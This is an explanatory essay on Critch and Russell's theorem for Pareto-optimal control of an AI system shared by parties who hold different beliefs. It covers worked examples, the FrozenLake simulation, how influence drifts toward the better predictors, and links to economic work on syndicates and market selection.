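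When the parties have the same beliefs, the theorem gives a simple rule. In the earlier example, weeding on a dry day is worth 10 to Alice and tidying on any day is worth 10 to Bob. If Alice has the larger weight, the robot should weed on dry days and tidy on wet ones. If Bob has the larger weight, it should always tidy. The robot checks the weather to find out whether weeding is worthwhile, but the weather doesn't change Alice's or Bob's weight.

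### Dividing a cake of unknown colour

Critch and Russell use an example about a cake to show how fixed weights fail. Alice and Bob's robot is about to see a cake, and it can give the whole cake to either of them or split it in half. Each of them values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it is red, Bob is 90% sure it is green, and each knows what the other thinks.

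If the robot always splits the cake, each of them gets 20. Suppose instead that the robot gives the whole cake to Alice if the cake is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, and Bob expects the same based on his own beliefs, so both prefer this bet to an even split.

A robot with fixed weights can't carry out the bet. Suppose it looks at the cake and then maximises r times Alice's utility plus (1 − r) times Bob's. Giving Alice everything scores 30r, giving Bob everything scores 30(1 − r), and splitting always scores 20. The result depends on r:

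- If r is below 1/3, Bob always gets the whole cake and Alice expects 0.
- If r is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot always splits the cake and each of them gets 20.
- If r is above 2/3, Alice always gets the whole cake and Bob expects 0.

At a weight of exactly 1/3, splitting the cake ties with giving it all to Bob. Even if the robot uses the colour to break the tie, Alice never gets more than half the cake, so she can't expect more than 20. At exactly 2/3, Bob can't expect more than 20 for the same reason. Critch and Russell conclude that every fixed weighting leaves at least one of them expecting less than the 27 they would expect from the bet.

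In the first version of Critch's example, Alice and Bob instead disagree about whether the robot's sensors will show the cake with a red or a green tint. The numbers are the same, because the bet depends only on what the robot will observe. Two companies could similarly end up betting on the reliability of a monitoring tool, even if they agree about the system it monitors.

This bet yields 30 units of utility in total whatever the colour, while an even split yields 40, so whether Alice and Bob should want the bet is a separate question.

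### Each party's view as a decision problem

To find a rule that works in general, Critch and Russell describe each party's view of the system's task as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. This is a standard model of a decision-maker that acts repeatedly without being able to see everything that matters. It has six parts:

- the possible states of the world, with a probability of starting in each;
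- the actions available to the system;
- the probability that each action, taken in a given state, leads to each next state;
- the observations the system might make, and how likely each one is in each state;
- a utility for every possible sequence of states;
- the number of steps.

Alice and Bob each have their own POMDP. These must share the same actions, observations and number of steps, because one system has to act in both. Everything else can differ, even the list of possible states. For example, Alice's model might include a state in which the system recognises that it is being tested, while Bob's has no such state. Each party's utility applies to a whole sequence of states, so a party can also care about patterns over time, such as never having two accidents in a row.

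Each party can now calculate the probability of any complete course of events by multiplying two factors. The first is the probability that the world produces those states and observations in response to the system's actions, and the parties may disagree about it. The second is the probability that the policy chooses those actions after each observation, which is the same for all parties because they all know the policy. The system's own choices are therefore no evidence about whose beliefs are better, so the system compares the parties' predictions only by how probable each party thought the observations were, given the system's past actions.

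### Deriving the rule

The cake robot has three possible actions for each of two colours, so it has nine policies that involve no randomness. Each policy has one expected utility for Alice and one for Bob, each calculated from that person's own beliefs.

| If the cake is red | If it is green | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Alice | All to Alice | 30 | 0 |
| All to Alice | Split | 29 | 18 |
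| All to Alice | All to Bob | 27 | 27 |
| Split | All to Bob | 18 | 29 |
| All to Bob | All to Bob | 0 | 30 |
| Split | Split | 20 | 20 |
| Split | All to Alice | 21 | 2 |
| All to Bob | Split | 2 | 21 |
| All to Bob | All to Alice | 3 | 3 |

The last four policies are worse for both people than the bet, so they are not Pareto-optimal. The first five are.

Each pair is a point on a graph with Alice's expectation on the horizontal axis and Bob's on the vertical. The robot can also choose between policies by lottery. If it tosses a fair coin to choose between the second and third policies in the table, Alice expects 28 and Bob expects 22.5, which is the midpoint of the line joining those policies' points. With lotteries, every point on or between such lines is available, so the available pairs form a convex polygon, meaning one with no dents. The Pareto-optimal pairs lie along its upper-right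 edge.

At any point on that edge, one can draw a straight line that touches the polygon there and leaves the rest of it on one side. The slope of the line gives a pair of weights, and the point has the highest weighted sum of any point in the polygon. So for every Pareto-optimal policy there are weights w₁ and w₂, adding up to 1, such that the policy maximises

w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂].

E₁ is the expectation under Alice's beliefs and E₂ is the expectation under Bob's. The bet maximises this sum whenever Alice's weight is between 2/11 and 9/11 (roughly 18% and 82%).

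The parties apply these fixed weights to whole policies before the robot has seen anything, and each party judges a policy by its own prior. This is consistent with the cake example, because the robot there applied fixed weights after seeing the colour, when Alice and Bob no longer disagreed about it. The robot still needs a way to choose each action as it goes along and end up carrying out the best policy.

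To find a policy that maximises the weighted sum, Critch and Russell imagine a coin that lands on "Alice" with probability w₁ and on "Bob" with probability w₂. The world then works as the named party believes, and the system's reward is that party's utility. The system never sees how the coin lands. The expected reward of any policy in this imaginary problem is w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂], so the best policies for the problem are those that maximise the weighted sum.

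This turns a two-party problem into an ordinary problem with one decision-maker, which researchers have known how to solve since the 1950s. Richard Bellman's principle of optimality lets the decision-maker start with the last step and work backwards. For each possible history, it chooses the action with the highest expected reward from that point on, without considering what it would have done after other histories.

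To calculate that expected reward, the system needs the probability that the coin landed on each party's name, given what it has observed. By Bayes' rule, this is proportional to the party's starting weight multiplied by the probability the party gave to those observations. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) states this result most directly.

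Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red. Alice's product is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Scaled to add up to 1, these become weights of 90% and 10%. Alice's weight is now above 2/3, so the robot gives her the whole cake. If the cake is green, the weights are reversed and Bob gets it, so the robot carries out the bet that no fixed weighting could.

Not every disagreement leads to a gamble under this rule. If each of them had been only 60% sure of a different colour, a red cake would have moved Alice's weight to 60%. That is below 2/3, so the robot would have split the cake. Each of them values half a cake two-thirds as much as a whole one, so the gamble is worthwhile only if they disagree fairly strongly.

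The general rule, which Critch and Russell call the Pareto-optimal control theorem, follows directly. After each history, the system chooses the action *a* that maximises

w₁ · P₁(observations so far) · E₁[U₁ if the system does *a*]
+ w₂ · P₂(observations so far) · E₂[U₂ if the system does *a*].

P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that the two parties' priors assign to the observations, taking the system's past actions as given. E₁ and E₂ are their expected utilities, updated on the history and assuming the system follows the policy afterwards. The system doesn't need to scale the weights to add up to 1, because scaling them would multiply every action's score by the same factor. With more parties, the sum has one term for each party.

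The two companies from the previous section show both parts of the rule at work. Their estimates of accident risk were 5% and 20%, so they gave an incident-free trial probabilities of 87% and 78%. Suppose they have equal starting weights, the trial goes well, and the system must decide whether to expand into a new service. Both companies value expansion at 10 if the system is safe and at −190 if it is accident-prone, and both value staying put at 0. The first company now sees a risk of about 2% and expects 6.6 from expanding. The second sees a risk of about 8% and expects −5.4. The score for expanding is

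(0.5 × 0.87 × 6.6) − (0.5 × 0.78 × 5.4) ≈ 0.8.

This is above 0, so the system expands even though the second company still thinks it shouldn't. No one had to decide which company was right about the risk.

Because the companies in this example have the same utilities, the rule gives the same result as averaging their priors. The average of 5% and 20% is 12.5%. A successful trial reduces this to about 4.5%, which is just low enough to make expansion worthwhile. If parties have the same beliefs but different utilities, they always assign the same probability to the observations. That probability multiplies every term equally, so the weights keep their original proportions. Critch and Russell thus recover Harsanyi's rule as a special case.

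Critch also explains the theorem in terms of bets. Suppose Alice is 90% sure that the Four Horsemen will appear tomorrow and Bob is 80% sure that they won't. They could bet some of their influence over the system on the outcome. If the parties could still agree on such a bet, and the system could settle it, their policy is not Pareto-optimal. A policy that follows the rule already includes all of these bets. With equal starting weights, Alice's weight would rise to about 82% if the Horsemen came and fall to about 11% if they didn't.

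Neither party has to believe in the hidden coin, which Critch calls a fiction. The coin links how the world works to whose wishes the system ought to serve, two questions that people usually keep separate. Critch speculates that a person who was unconsciously balancing several outlooks in this way might feel that they were learning the answers to moral questions by observing the world.

Desai and colleagues also programmed the rule into a simple simulated agent, and its behaviour fitted the bet-settling interpretation.

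### What the theorem assumes

The system must keep a complete record of its observations and actions, because both the weights and the expected utilities can depend on anything in that record. It must also be able to choose its policy by lottery, drawing once before its first observation and following the chosen policy from then on. Without lotteries, the available pairs of expected utilities would be separate points instead of a polygon. A Pareto-optimal policy could then lie below the line joining two others, and no choice of weights would select it.

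The agreement must last for a known number of steps, since the calculation starts from the last one. The theorem Critch and Russell prove therefore doesn't cover an agreement with no end date. In their model the parties also do nothing once the system is running, but Critch and Russell acknowledge that real owners would keep acting in the same world as the system.

The parties must also have common knowledge of the policy and of each other's priors. In the reviews that NeurIPS (2018) published with the paper by Desai and colleagues, two reviewers questioned how practical this is. One doubted that people would be willing or able to state their beliefs precisely enough. The other pointed out that people often can't give exact probabilities, and that researchers have developed planning methods for imprecise ones. The second reviewer also objected to the name "reinforcement learning", which normally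 means learning from rewards by trial and error. Here the parties supply complete models in advance, and the system only has to plan.

The first of these reviewers also suspected that people would often choose a fair plan over a Pareto-optimal one that treated them unfairly. But the theorem covers every Pareto-optimal policy, from those that serve only Alice to those that serve only Bob. Parties who want a fair policy have to choose starting weights that produce one, because the theorem does not specify the weights.

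If one of those weights is zero, a policy can maximise the weighted sum without being fully Pareto-optimal. Suppose Bob's weight is zero, and the robot weeds on dry days and stands idle on wet ones. Alice gets the most she can, so this policy maximises the weighted sum. But the robot could tidy Bob's workshop on wet days without making Alice worse off. The idle policy is therefore only *weakly* Pareto-optimal, which means that no other policy would be better for both of them.

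Critch's first paper and the 2018 paper define Pareto-optimality in this weak sense, so the idle policy counts as Pareto-optimal. Critch and Russell use the stronger definition, under which a policy fails if someone could gain without anyone else losing. The idle policy fails by that definition, so their theorem is slightly too broad because it allows zero weights. Requiring every starting weight to be above zero fixes this, since the rule then always gives a policy that is Pareto-optimal in the strong sense. The requirement doesn't exclude any such policy, because the set of possible expected utilities has only finitely many corners. A party that wants almost no influence can accept a tiny weight, and the system will still help it whenever it can do so without making the others worse off.

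The formula also cannot rank actions if the system observes something that every party thought impossible, because every term in the sum is then zero. The parties could give at least a small probability to every observation the system might make, or agree on a fallback, such as having the system shut down and consult them.

### Wilson's syndicates

Critch wrote in 2017 that none of the related work he surveyed dealt with objectives from people with differing beliefs, and Desai and colleagues repeated this in 2018. MIRI announced the theorem as "a new result in the theory of conflict resolution". Two of the three NeurIPS reviewers also thought the work was new, and one called it the first of its kind as far as they knew.

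But the economist Robert Wilson had worked on a very similar problem fifty years earlier. His *A Pareto-Optimal Dividend Policy* (1967) derived a policy for a group that pays out dividends over a series of periods. In the special case he could solve, the group acts like one person whose probabilities and attitude to risk are compounds of the members' own. The next year, his *The Theory of Syndicates* studied the general problem of a "syndicate", a group that must make a joint decision under uncertainty and share the payoff. It explicitly allowed the members to differ in both their probabilities and their attitudes to risk. Neither Critch and Russell nor Desai and colleagues cite Wilson, and none of the NeurIPS reviewers mentions him.

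The resemblance is easiest to see in later work that builds on Wilson's. Gollier (2003), in *Who should we believe?*, considers a group whose members have shared what they know and still disagree, which is also the situation that Critch and Russell assume. In each possible state of the world, an efficient group divides its wealth so as to maximise the sum, over all members, of

(member's weight) × (member's probability for that state) × (member's utility).

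This is the Pareto-optimal control theorem for a single decision, with a state of the world in place of a history of observations. Gollier calls it a "cake-sharing problem".

*Wilson's Theory of Syndicates Revisited* (Amershi and Stoeckenius, 1981) gives an example of how the formula divides money. Two members each have a utility equal to the logarithm of the amount they receive, so every doubling of the amount is worth the same to them. The state is a number *s* between 0 and 1. One member thinks all values are equally likely, and the other thinks higher values are more likely, with probability density 2*s*. With equal weights, they should divide any payoff in the ratio 1 to 2*s*. At *s* = 1/2 they share it equally, and at *s* = 1 the second member gets two-thirds. Each member's share equals the weight that the hidden coin would give them.

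The same calculation applies to the $100 that Alice and Bob staked on Michael Jackson's birth year, when each was 80% sure of a different year. With logarithmic utilities and equal weights, the best arrangement is a partial bet that pays $80 to whoever was right and $20 to the other.

Wilson also asked when a syndicate behaves like a single person with one set of probabilities and one utility function for money. The logarithmic pair does, with probabilities halfway between the two members' own. Amershi and Stoeckenius (1983) show in *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules* that the pair can't if the second member's utility is instead the square root of the amount. Wilson had argued that a group with differing beliefs behaves like one person exactly when, in each state, every member's share follows a straight-line formula in the total payoff. Amershi and Stoeckenius show that this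 condition is sufficient but not necessary.

This is consistent with Critch and Russell, who can always reduce several parties to one decision-maker because that decision-maker's utility function depends on how the hidden coin landed. Wilson required a single utility function that depended only on the payoff. Gollier describes the general case similarly, as a group whose utility varies with the state even though no member's does.

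The difference matters when a third party wants to join. In a syndicate that behaves like one person, the existing members could describe themselves to a newcomer with one set of probabilities and one utility function. Amershi and Stoeckenius give an example of three people who together behave like one person, although two of them would not do so on their own. Those two would each have to describe their own probabilities and utility function to the third. The members of a shared AI system will probably have to do the same. Critch notes that the hidden-coin method can add parties one at a time in any order, but the system still has to store every party's beliefs and utilities.

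In economics, Gollier shows that an efficient group gives more influence to the beliefs of members who bear more of its risk. Suppose everyone except Alice thinks that two states are equally likely, and she thinks the second is 1% more likely than the first. If she bears a quarter of the group's risk, the group should act as if the second state were 0.25% more likely than the first. A fully insured member's beliefs should have no effect. How far a party's beliefs sway the group therefore depends on its willingness to take risks as well as on the starting weights.

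Wilson and his successors therefore deserve credit for the central principle, that an efficient group multiplies each member's weight by the probability the member gave to what happened. They were also the first to work out many of its consequences. Wilson's 1967 paper covers a series of decisions, but only in a special case about dividends. Critch, Russell and Desai extended the principle to a system that sees only part of the world, whose actions affect what it will observe next, and whose owners care about outcomes that can't be divided like money. They describe the mathematics as simple and say it uses only basic facts about convexity and linear algebra.

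## How each party's influence changes as the system runs

After each observation, the Pareto-optimal rule multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party had assigned to that observation. A single observation usually changes the weights only a little, but a shared system may make thousands of observations, and the changes compound.

### A ten-point disagreement over a year

Suppose two companies share a system that runs a power grid, and each day has a 60% chance of high demand, independent of other days. The first company always predicts a 60% chance of high demand, and the second always predicts 50%. They start with equal weights, so the odds of control are 1 to 1.

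A high-demand day multiplies the odds in the first company's favour by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. Any other day multiplies them by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition: a high-demand day adds 0.1823 to the log-odds, and any other day subtracts 0.2231. The average change per day is

(0.6 × 0.1823) − (0.4 × 0.2231) ≈ 0.0201.

After 100 days the log-odds have typically risen by about 2.01, so the odds are about 7.5 to 1 and the first company has 88% of the weight. After a year the log-odds have risen by about 7.35, so the odds are about 1,550 to 1. The second company then has less than a thousandth of the weight, although its forecast was only ten points off.

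Luck matters a good deal at first. After 100 days, the standard deviation of the log-odds is about as large as the drift, and the second company still has an 18% chance of being ahead. But the drift grows in proportion to the number of days, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root, so after a year the second company's chance is about 2%. These odds depend on the number of observations, so a system that made 1,000 independent observations of this sort every day would reach the one-year odds in under nine hours.

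The second company has no reason to expect this when it signs. If demand were high on half of all days, the log-odds would move in its favour by 0.0204 a day. Each company therefore expects to be more than 7 to 1 ahead after 100 days.

The speed depends heavily on the size of the error:

| Second company's probability | Average daily change in log-odds | Typical odds after 100 days | Typical odds after a year |
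|---|---|---|---|
| 59% | 0.0002 | 1.02 to 1 | 1.08 to 1 |
| 55% | 0.0051 | 1.7 to 1 | 6.4 to 1 |
| 50% | 0.0201 | 7.5 to 1 | 1,550 to 1 |
| 40% | 0.0811 | 3,300 to 1 | 7 trillion to 1 |

Doubling the error roughly quadruples the drift. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) found the same pattern among investors who repeatedly bet on future events. When investors bet in proportion to their beliefs, the ratio of their wealth follows the same formula as the odds of control. An investor whose probabilities are off by ε can expect to keep a large share of the wealth against a perfectly informed rival for at most on the order of 1/ε² periods. An agreement that lasts a year can therefore tolerate an error of one percentage point but not ten.

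The daily drift is the difference between two *relative entropies*. A party's relative entropy measures how far its probabilities are from the true ones. It is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of the true probability times the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the party's probability. It is 0 for the first company and 0.0201 for the second.

The measure also shows which party gains influence when all of them are wrong. If the companies had said 50% and 70%, both would have been ten points off, but their relative entropies would have been 0.0201 and 0.0226. Control would have shifted slowly to the company that said 50%. A party with nearly all the weight has predicted better than its partners, but its predictions may still be poor.

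### Parties that expect to learn

The second company lost so much influence because it kept forecasting 50% after months of contrary evidence. A prior covers whole histories, so the company could have built into its prior how its forecasts would change as the system observed more.

Suppose the second company had given a 90% chance to "high demand on half of all days" and a 10% chance to "high demand on 60% of days". The probability it gave to any history would be at least a tenth of the first company's. If the two companies started with equal weights, the first company's weight could never exceed ten times the second's, however long the system ran. Easley and colleagues prove more generally that there is a limit to how far an investor can fall behind a perfectly informed rival if the investor considers finitely many possibilities, including the true one.

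A party with no idea of the true frequency could instead start by treating every frequency from 0 to 100% as equally likely. If demand was high on exactly 60% of days, the odds against that party would be about 8 to 1 after 100 days, slightly worse than for the company that always said 50%. After a year they would be only about 16 to 1, compared with 1,550 to 1 for that company. The odds would keep growing roughly with the square root of the number of days, so this party would also eventually lose nearly all its influence, but far more slowly.

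A party should therefore be wary of submitting a single best estimate. Giving some probability to each rival view it considers possible limits how much influence it can lose to parties who hold that view.

### When the weights move and the actions stay the same

A change in the weights affects what the system does only if a different action then has the highest score. In Critch and Russell's cake example, the robot splits the cake whenever Alice's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, so the odds can move between 1 to 2 and 2 to 1 without either person noticing.

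Suppose the two companies divided something like this cake every day, with the same utilities. The system would split it until the odds passed 2 to 1, which takes about 35 days at the average rate of drift, and would then give all of it to the first company. With luck, either company could get the whole cake sooner. At the start, four high-demand days in a row would take the odds past 2 to 1, and four days in a row without high demand would take them past 1 to 2, where the second company gets everything. The weights change every day, but the companies' shares change only when the odds cross one of these thresholds.

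How suddenly the system's behavior changes as the weights shift depends on what the parties want. If they are dividing money and have logarithmic utilities, every shift in the weights changes the division. If they agree on what the system should do next, the weights don't affect that action, but they keep shifting unless the parties make the same predictions, and they will matter at the next conflict. A party that watches only the system's actions may therefore not notice that it has lost most of its influence.

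### The FrozenLake experiment

Desai and colleagues saw this happen in a small simulation. They modified FrozenLake, a standard test environment in which an agent crosses a grid by moving north, south, east or west. On slippery ice, a move fails with probability 0.2, and the agent lands on a neighbouring square other than the intended one. The agent can always observe its position.

The two simulated parties wanted the agent to reach different goals. The first party was certain that moves on the ice always succeed, and the second believed that the ice was slippery. Desai and colleagues computed the agent's policy with a planning method that finds the best action for a sample of 331 possible beliefs. They then ran the policy on both kinds of ice.

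When moves always succeeded, the agent first headed for the second party's goal in the top-right corner. Each clean move was evidence for the first party, which had given it a probability of 1, while the second had given it 0.8. After eight clean moves the odds had shifted towards the first party by a factor of

(1/0.8)⁸ ≈ 6,

and the agent turned down towards the first party's goal. Each clean move had shifted the odds by the same factor, but only the last of the eight changed the agent's direction.

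On slippery ice, the agent slipped on its first move. The first party had given this a probability of 0, so that party's weight fell to 0 and stayed there. The agent went to the second party's goal.

Desai and colleagues also studied when a losing party would be tempted to end the cooperation. At each point on the two routes, they simulated the rest of the journey 100 times in the world the losing party believed in, and averaged the reward that party would get. When moves always succeeded, the second party's estimate stayed high until the agent turned, then fell sharply. On slippery ice, the first party could see after one slip that the agent would never reach its goal.

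So the second party would have had little reason to quit during the eight moves in which it was losing influence, but a strong reason immediately afterwards. It might also have felt cheated. By its own estimate of the ice, eight clean moves in a row had a probability of about 17%, so it could put them down to luck and think the agent was turning away by mistake. Critch and Russell acknowledge that such agreements help only if the parties will still uphold them after the system has settled the bets. Holding a losing party to the agreement requires votes, vetoes or keys, which the simulation did not include.

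The experiment shows very little about real agreements because it used one grid, one pair of beliefs and two parties that couldn't learn, negotiate or leave. The theorem already implied that the agent would shift towards the better predictor, so the runs mainly confirm that the program followed the rule. The estimates of the losing party's prospects are more informative because they show how suddenly a party's interest in the agreement can disappear, although nobody measured whether people in that position would quit.

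### The cost of being certain

The first party in the experiment lost all its influence in one move because the rule multiplies weights, and no later observation can raise a weight of zero. Even if moves had failed only once in a million times, making the party's belief almost perfect, the first failure would still have ended its influence.

If it had given a slip a probability of 1 in 1,000, eight clean moves would have shifted the odds in its favour by a factor of 5.91 instead of 5.96, which is only slightly less. A slip would have shifted the odds against it by a factor of 200, but 24 clean moves would have made up the loss.

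Easley and colleagues show that an investor who repeatedly bets nothing on an outcome that can happen will lose all their wealth. In a shared system, the relevant outcomes are the system's observations, which include false alarms and readings from broken sensors. A company that is certain its security can't fail must still assign some probability to a false alarm. Otherwise one could permanently remove the company's influence, even if its security was as good as it claimed.

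Overwhelming odds can have much the same effect as certainty if the world changes. Suppose that after the first year, high demand occurs on only half of all days. The second company's forecast is now exactly right, but it starts 1,550 to 1 behind and gains 0.0204 a day in log odds, so it needs almost another year to draw level. Until then, the system gives more weight to the company whose forecast is out of date. Easley and colleagues prove that after even one such change, an ordinary Bayesian learner's losses can grow in proportion to the length of the whole run. They suggest adding a small amount to every weight after each update, which keeps each party's influence from falling too close to zero.

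They also found that the updating has to be accurate. In their example, a learner compares two models, one of them correct, and randomly gives each new observation too much or too little weight. Even if these errors are tiny and average to zero, the learner never settles on the correct model. A shared system that only approximated the rule might likewise keep shifting control back and forth in response to recent chance events.

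### The same drift in markets

Economists had studied this drift in markets for years before Critch derived his rule. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, trace the idea to economists of the 1950s and 1960s, who argued that irrational traders lose their money to rational ones, so rational traders end up setting prices. Whether this is true depends on how else the traders differ. A trader who forecasts badly but saves a lot might do better than one who forecasts well and spends everything.

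Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, let traders choose how much to save. Among traders with the same discount factor (the value a trader puts on a unit of utility one period from now, compared with a unit today), those who predicted accurately prospered and drove the others out of the market. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the result to every Pareto-optimal allocation in their model. Whether a trader survives, meaning that the trader's consumption doesn't shrink to nothing, depends only on discount factors and beliefs. Attitudes to risk affect how much a trader consumes along the way, but not who survives.

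The reason is visible in the condition that an efficient allocation has to meet, which Blume and Easley (2006) set out in *The Market Organism*. Suppose an economy has two traders with weights w₁ and w₂ and discount factors β₁ and β₂. After *t* periods they consume c₁ and c₂. Moving a little consumption from one to the other must not raise the weighted sum of their expected utilities, so

w₁ · β₁ᵗ · P₁(events so far) · u₁′(c₁) = w₂ · β₂ᵗ · P₂(events so far) · u₂′(c₂).

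Here u′ is marginal utility, the extra utility from a little more consumption. Rearranging gives

u₂′(c₂) / u₁′(c₁) = (w₁/w₂) × (β₁/β₂)ᵗ × P₁(events so far) / P₂(events so far).

The last factor is the likelihood ratio that shifts control in the Pareto-optimal control theorem. If the right-hand side grows without limit, so must the second trader's marginal utility, because total consumption is bounded. In this model, that happens only as the second trader's consumption falls towards zero. With logarithmic utilities and equal discount factors, the traders' shares equal the system's weights, as in Wilson's syndicates.

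In the logarithmic case, the market price of a bet on an event is the average of the traders' probabilities, weighted by their wealth. As wealth moves to the better forecasters, the price changes as a Bayesian's estimate would, so Blume and Easley conclude that the market is a Bayesian learner. Critch and Russell's imaginary coin plays the same role in a shared system, with each party's influence in place of a trader's wealth.

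The traders bring this about voluntarily. Blume and Easley explain that each trader, looking far enough ahead, believes that almost none of the futures the others expect can happen. Each is therefore willing to give up all consumption in those futures in return for more in the futures it does expect. Only one set of futures can happen, and the traders who expected a different set have already sold their consumption in the future that occurs. A party to a shared system makes the same trade when it accepts the Pareto-optimal rule.

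A party's patience can matter more than the accuracy of its forecasts. Blume and Easley give each trader a *survival index*, the logarithm of the discount factor minus the relative entropy of the trader's beliefs, and prove that any trader whose index is below the highest will vanish. Suppose the company that said 60% discounted the future by 4% per period and the one that said 50% discounted it by 1%. Their indices would be about −0.041 and −0.030, so the worse forecaster would end up with everything. In a shared system, this effect would appear in the parties' utilities instead of their weights. A government that cares mostly about the next few years would trade later influence for more now, even if its forecasts were perfect.

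When two traders have the same index but different beliefs, neither permanently takes over. For example, if the true frequency is 60%, a party that says 50% and one that says about 69.5% are equally far from the truth by relative entropy. *The Market Organism* shows that each trader will hold nearly all the wealth for a lasting fraction of the time and almost none for another. Two equally inaccurate states sharing a system could therefore expect control to swing between them, with each swing lasting a long time.

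### Markets in which accurate traders lose

These results assume complete markets, in which people can trade on every possible event. Blume and Easley show that when some bets are unavailable, inaccurate traders can survive and accurate ones can vanish. In one of their examples, overly optimistic traders push asset prices so high that accurate traders sensibly spend now instead of investing, and then have too little saved to survive. Coury and Sciubba (2012), in *Belief heterogeneity and survival in incomplete markets*, found that whatever the traders' discount factors, such markets favour a range of beliefs, some of which never come to match the truth.

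A Pareto-optimal policy resembles a complete market because it includes every worthwhile bet that the system's observations and actions can settle. An agreement that allowed only a few of these bets would be like an incomplete market, and the parties couldn't assume that influence would go to the best forecaster. Events that the system never observes can't shift the weights, so a party can be badly wrong about them without losing influence.

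Selection can also fail in complete markets. *Survival and long-run dynamics with heterogeneous beliefs under recursive preferences* (Borovička, 2013) examines recursive preferences, which don't simply add up utility from one period to the next. With these, accurate and inaccurate traders can both survive, or the less accurate can dominate. Critch and Russell's rule would still shift the weights according to the parties' predictions, because the weights don't depend on preferences. But the rule was derived for parties that maximise expected utility, which traders with recursive preferences generally don't, so it might not give such traders an efficient policy.

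Very large groups are another exception. In *Market selection in large economies*, Massari (2019) considers one group of traders who know the true probabilities and another whose members hold infinitely many different fixed opinions about how often an event happens. Everyone in the second group is wrong, but someone's opinion will always match how often the event actually happened. If the traders are not too averse to risk, the second group also saves more, because its members expect high returns in the futures they consider likely. The informed group then loses all its wealth to traders who were merely lucky. This shouldn't affect two states or a handful of companies, but a system shared by millions of users, each with a separate weight, would be closer to Massari's case.

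## Whether to let the agreement reward better predictions

Parties who don't want to risk losing nearly all their influence to a better predictor could sign an agreement that limits or excludes bets between them. That would treat the losers better, but fewer parties might be willing to join.

### Cooperation and fairness

Critch explained this trade-off to Filan using the podcast they were recording with a service called Zencastr. Suppose Critch assumes that Zencastr protects its users' privacy, and Filan knows that it doesn't. Both are happy to record. Later Critch learns that someone downloaded the audio and recovered his neighbour's conversations from the background. He took part only because he was wrong about the service, and otherwise there might have been no podcast. A shared system that follows the Pareto-optimal rule settles a small bet like this at every step.

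The trade-off arises even when neither person hides what they know. Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs about the cake, and the bet that raises each one's expected payoff from 20 to 27 still leaves one of them with nothing.

Critch doesn't recommend that anyone follow his theorem. He told Filan that he sees it as partly a negative result, because it shows what parties get if they pursue every improvement they can see beforehand, and some of the outcomes are bad. He would add fairness as a constraint, but he doesn't know how much cooperation to give up for it. When asked how the work could make the world worse, he imagined somebody simply running the formula. People would sign because the plan looked excellent by their own beliefs, and those whose beliefs were wrong would be badly hurt. He thought this was unlikely.

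### The comparison with stock markets

Filan pointed out that societies already have institutions that reward people for knowing more. When two people trade a share, the one who better understands the company has the advantage, yet stock markets are stable and seem to leave most people better off. Critch, a former algorithmic trader, wouldn't agree that people broadly accept this. He compared it to telling a room of 30 people that everyone is clearly fine with meeting at 6 a.m., when several may object but stay silent because nobody else has spoken. He also mentioned the Occupy Wall Street protests. Markets encourage people to become better at prediction, but the few who can afford the best predictions may end up with most of the resources.

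The discussion then turned to index funds, which let someone who knows nothing about individual companies buy a small piece of all of them and do about as well as the market. Critch answered that nobody becomes a billionaire that way. Filan doubted that uninformed people have this protection outside stock markets, but the Pareto-optimal rule offers a close equivalent. Suppose three companies start with equal weights, and the third has no view of its own about demand for electricity. If its prior is an equal mixture of the other two companies' priors, the probability it assigns to any observations is always the average of theirs, so its weight stays at exactly one third. This doesn't help a party that is confident and wrong, because such a party sees no reason to defer to the others.

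### Why economists distrust these agreements

Two trades can have the same mathematical structure and still differ in whether they make people better off. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) compares a swap with a bet. Alice prefers apples and Bob prefers bananas, so they swap fruit. Ann and Bill each stake a dollar on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, which Ann gives a probability of 2/3 and Bill gives 1/3. All four people prefer their trade to no trade, but Ann and Bill can't both be right about oil, while a difference in taste doesn't require anyone to be mistaken.

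*Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2013) adds the case of a woman who sells a ring for $100. If the buyer finds it beautiful, the sale is good for both of them. If he buys it because he thinks it will let him see the future, and she thinks it won't, the sale happens only because one of them is wrong.

The cake bet has the same flaw as the bet on oil. If the cake is red with probability *p*, Alice expects 30*p* and Bob expects 30(1 − *p*). Alice does at least as well as with an even split only if *p* is at least 2/3, and Bob only if *p* is at most 1/3, so if they shared a belief, at least one of them would refuse the bet. They favour it only because their beliefs conflict. This is a **spurious agreement**, which Mongin called "spurious unanimity".

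With more parties, a spurious agreement can hurt almost everyone. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) describes a population divided into *N* equal groups, each certain that a different state of the world will occur. A proposed project would benefit the group that turns out to be right and harm all the others. Everyone knows this beforehand, but everyone supports the project because each group is certain that it is right.

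### Tests for a hidden bet

A ban on every agreement between people who disagree would go too far, because the disagreement may be incidental. In an example from Gilboa and colleagues, Agnes has an idea for a company and gives it a 90% chance of success, but she won't risk her own $1 million on it. Barry gives it only a 30% chance, but he will put up the money for half the profit. Both would want this deal if they agreed on any probability of success above about 18%, so it doesn't depend on their disagreement.

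Their **no-betting** test has two conditions. Everyone whom the change affects must prefer the new plan to the old one by their own beliefs, and there must also be some single belief under which they would all prefer it. Nobody has to hold that belief. If *f* is the new plan and *g* the old one, the second condition is that there are probabilities p(s) for the possible states *s* such that

Σ p(s) · [Uᵢ(*f* in state *s*) − Uᵢ(*g* in state *s*)] > 0 for every affected party *i*.

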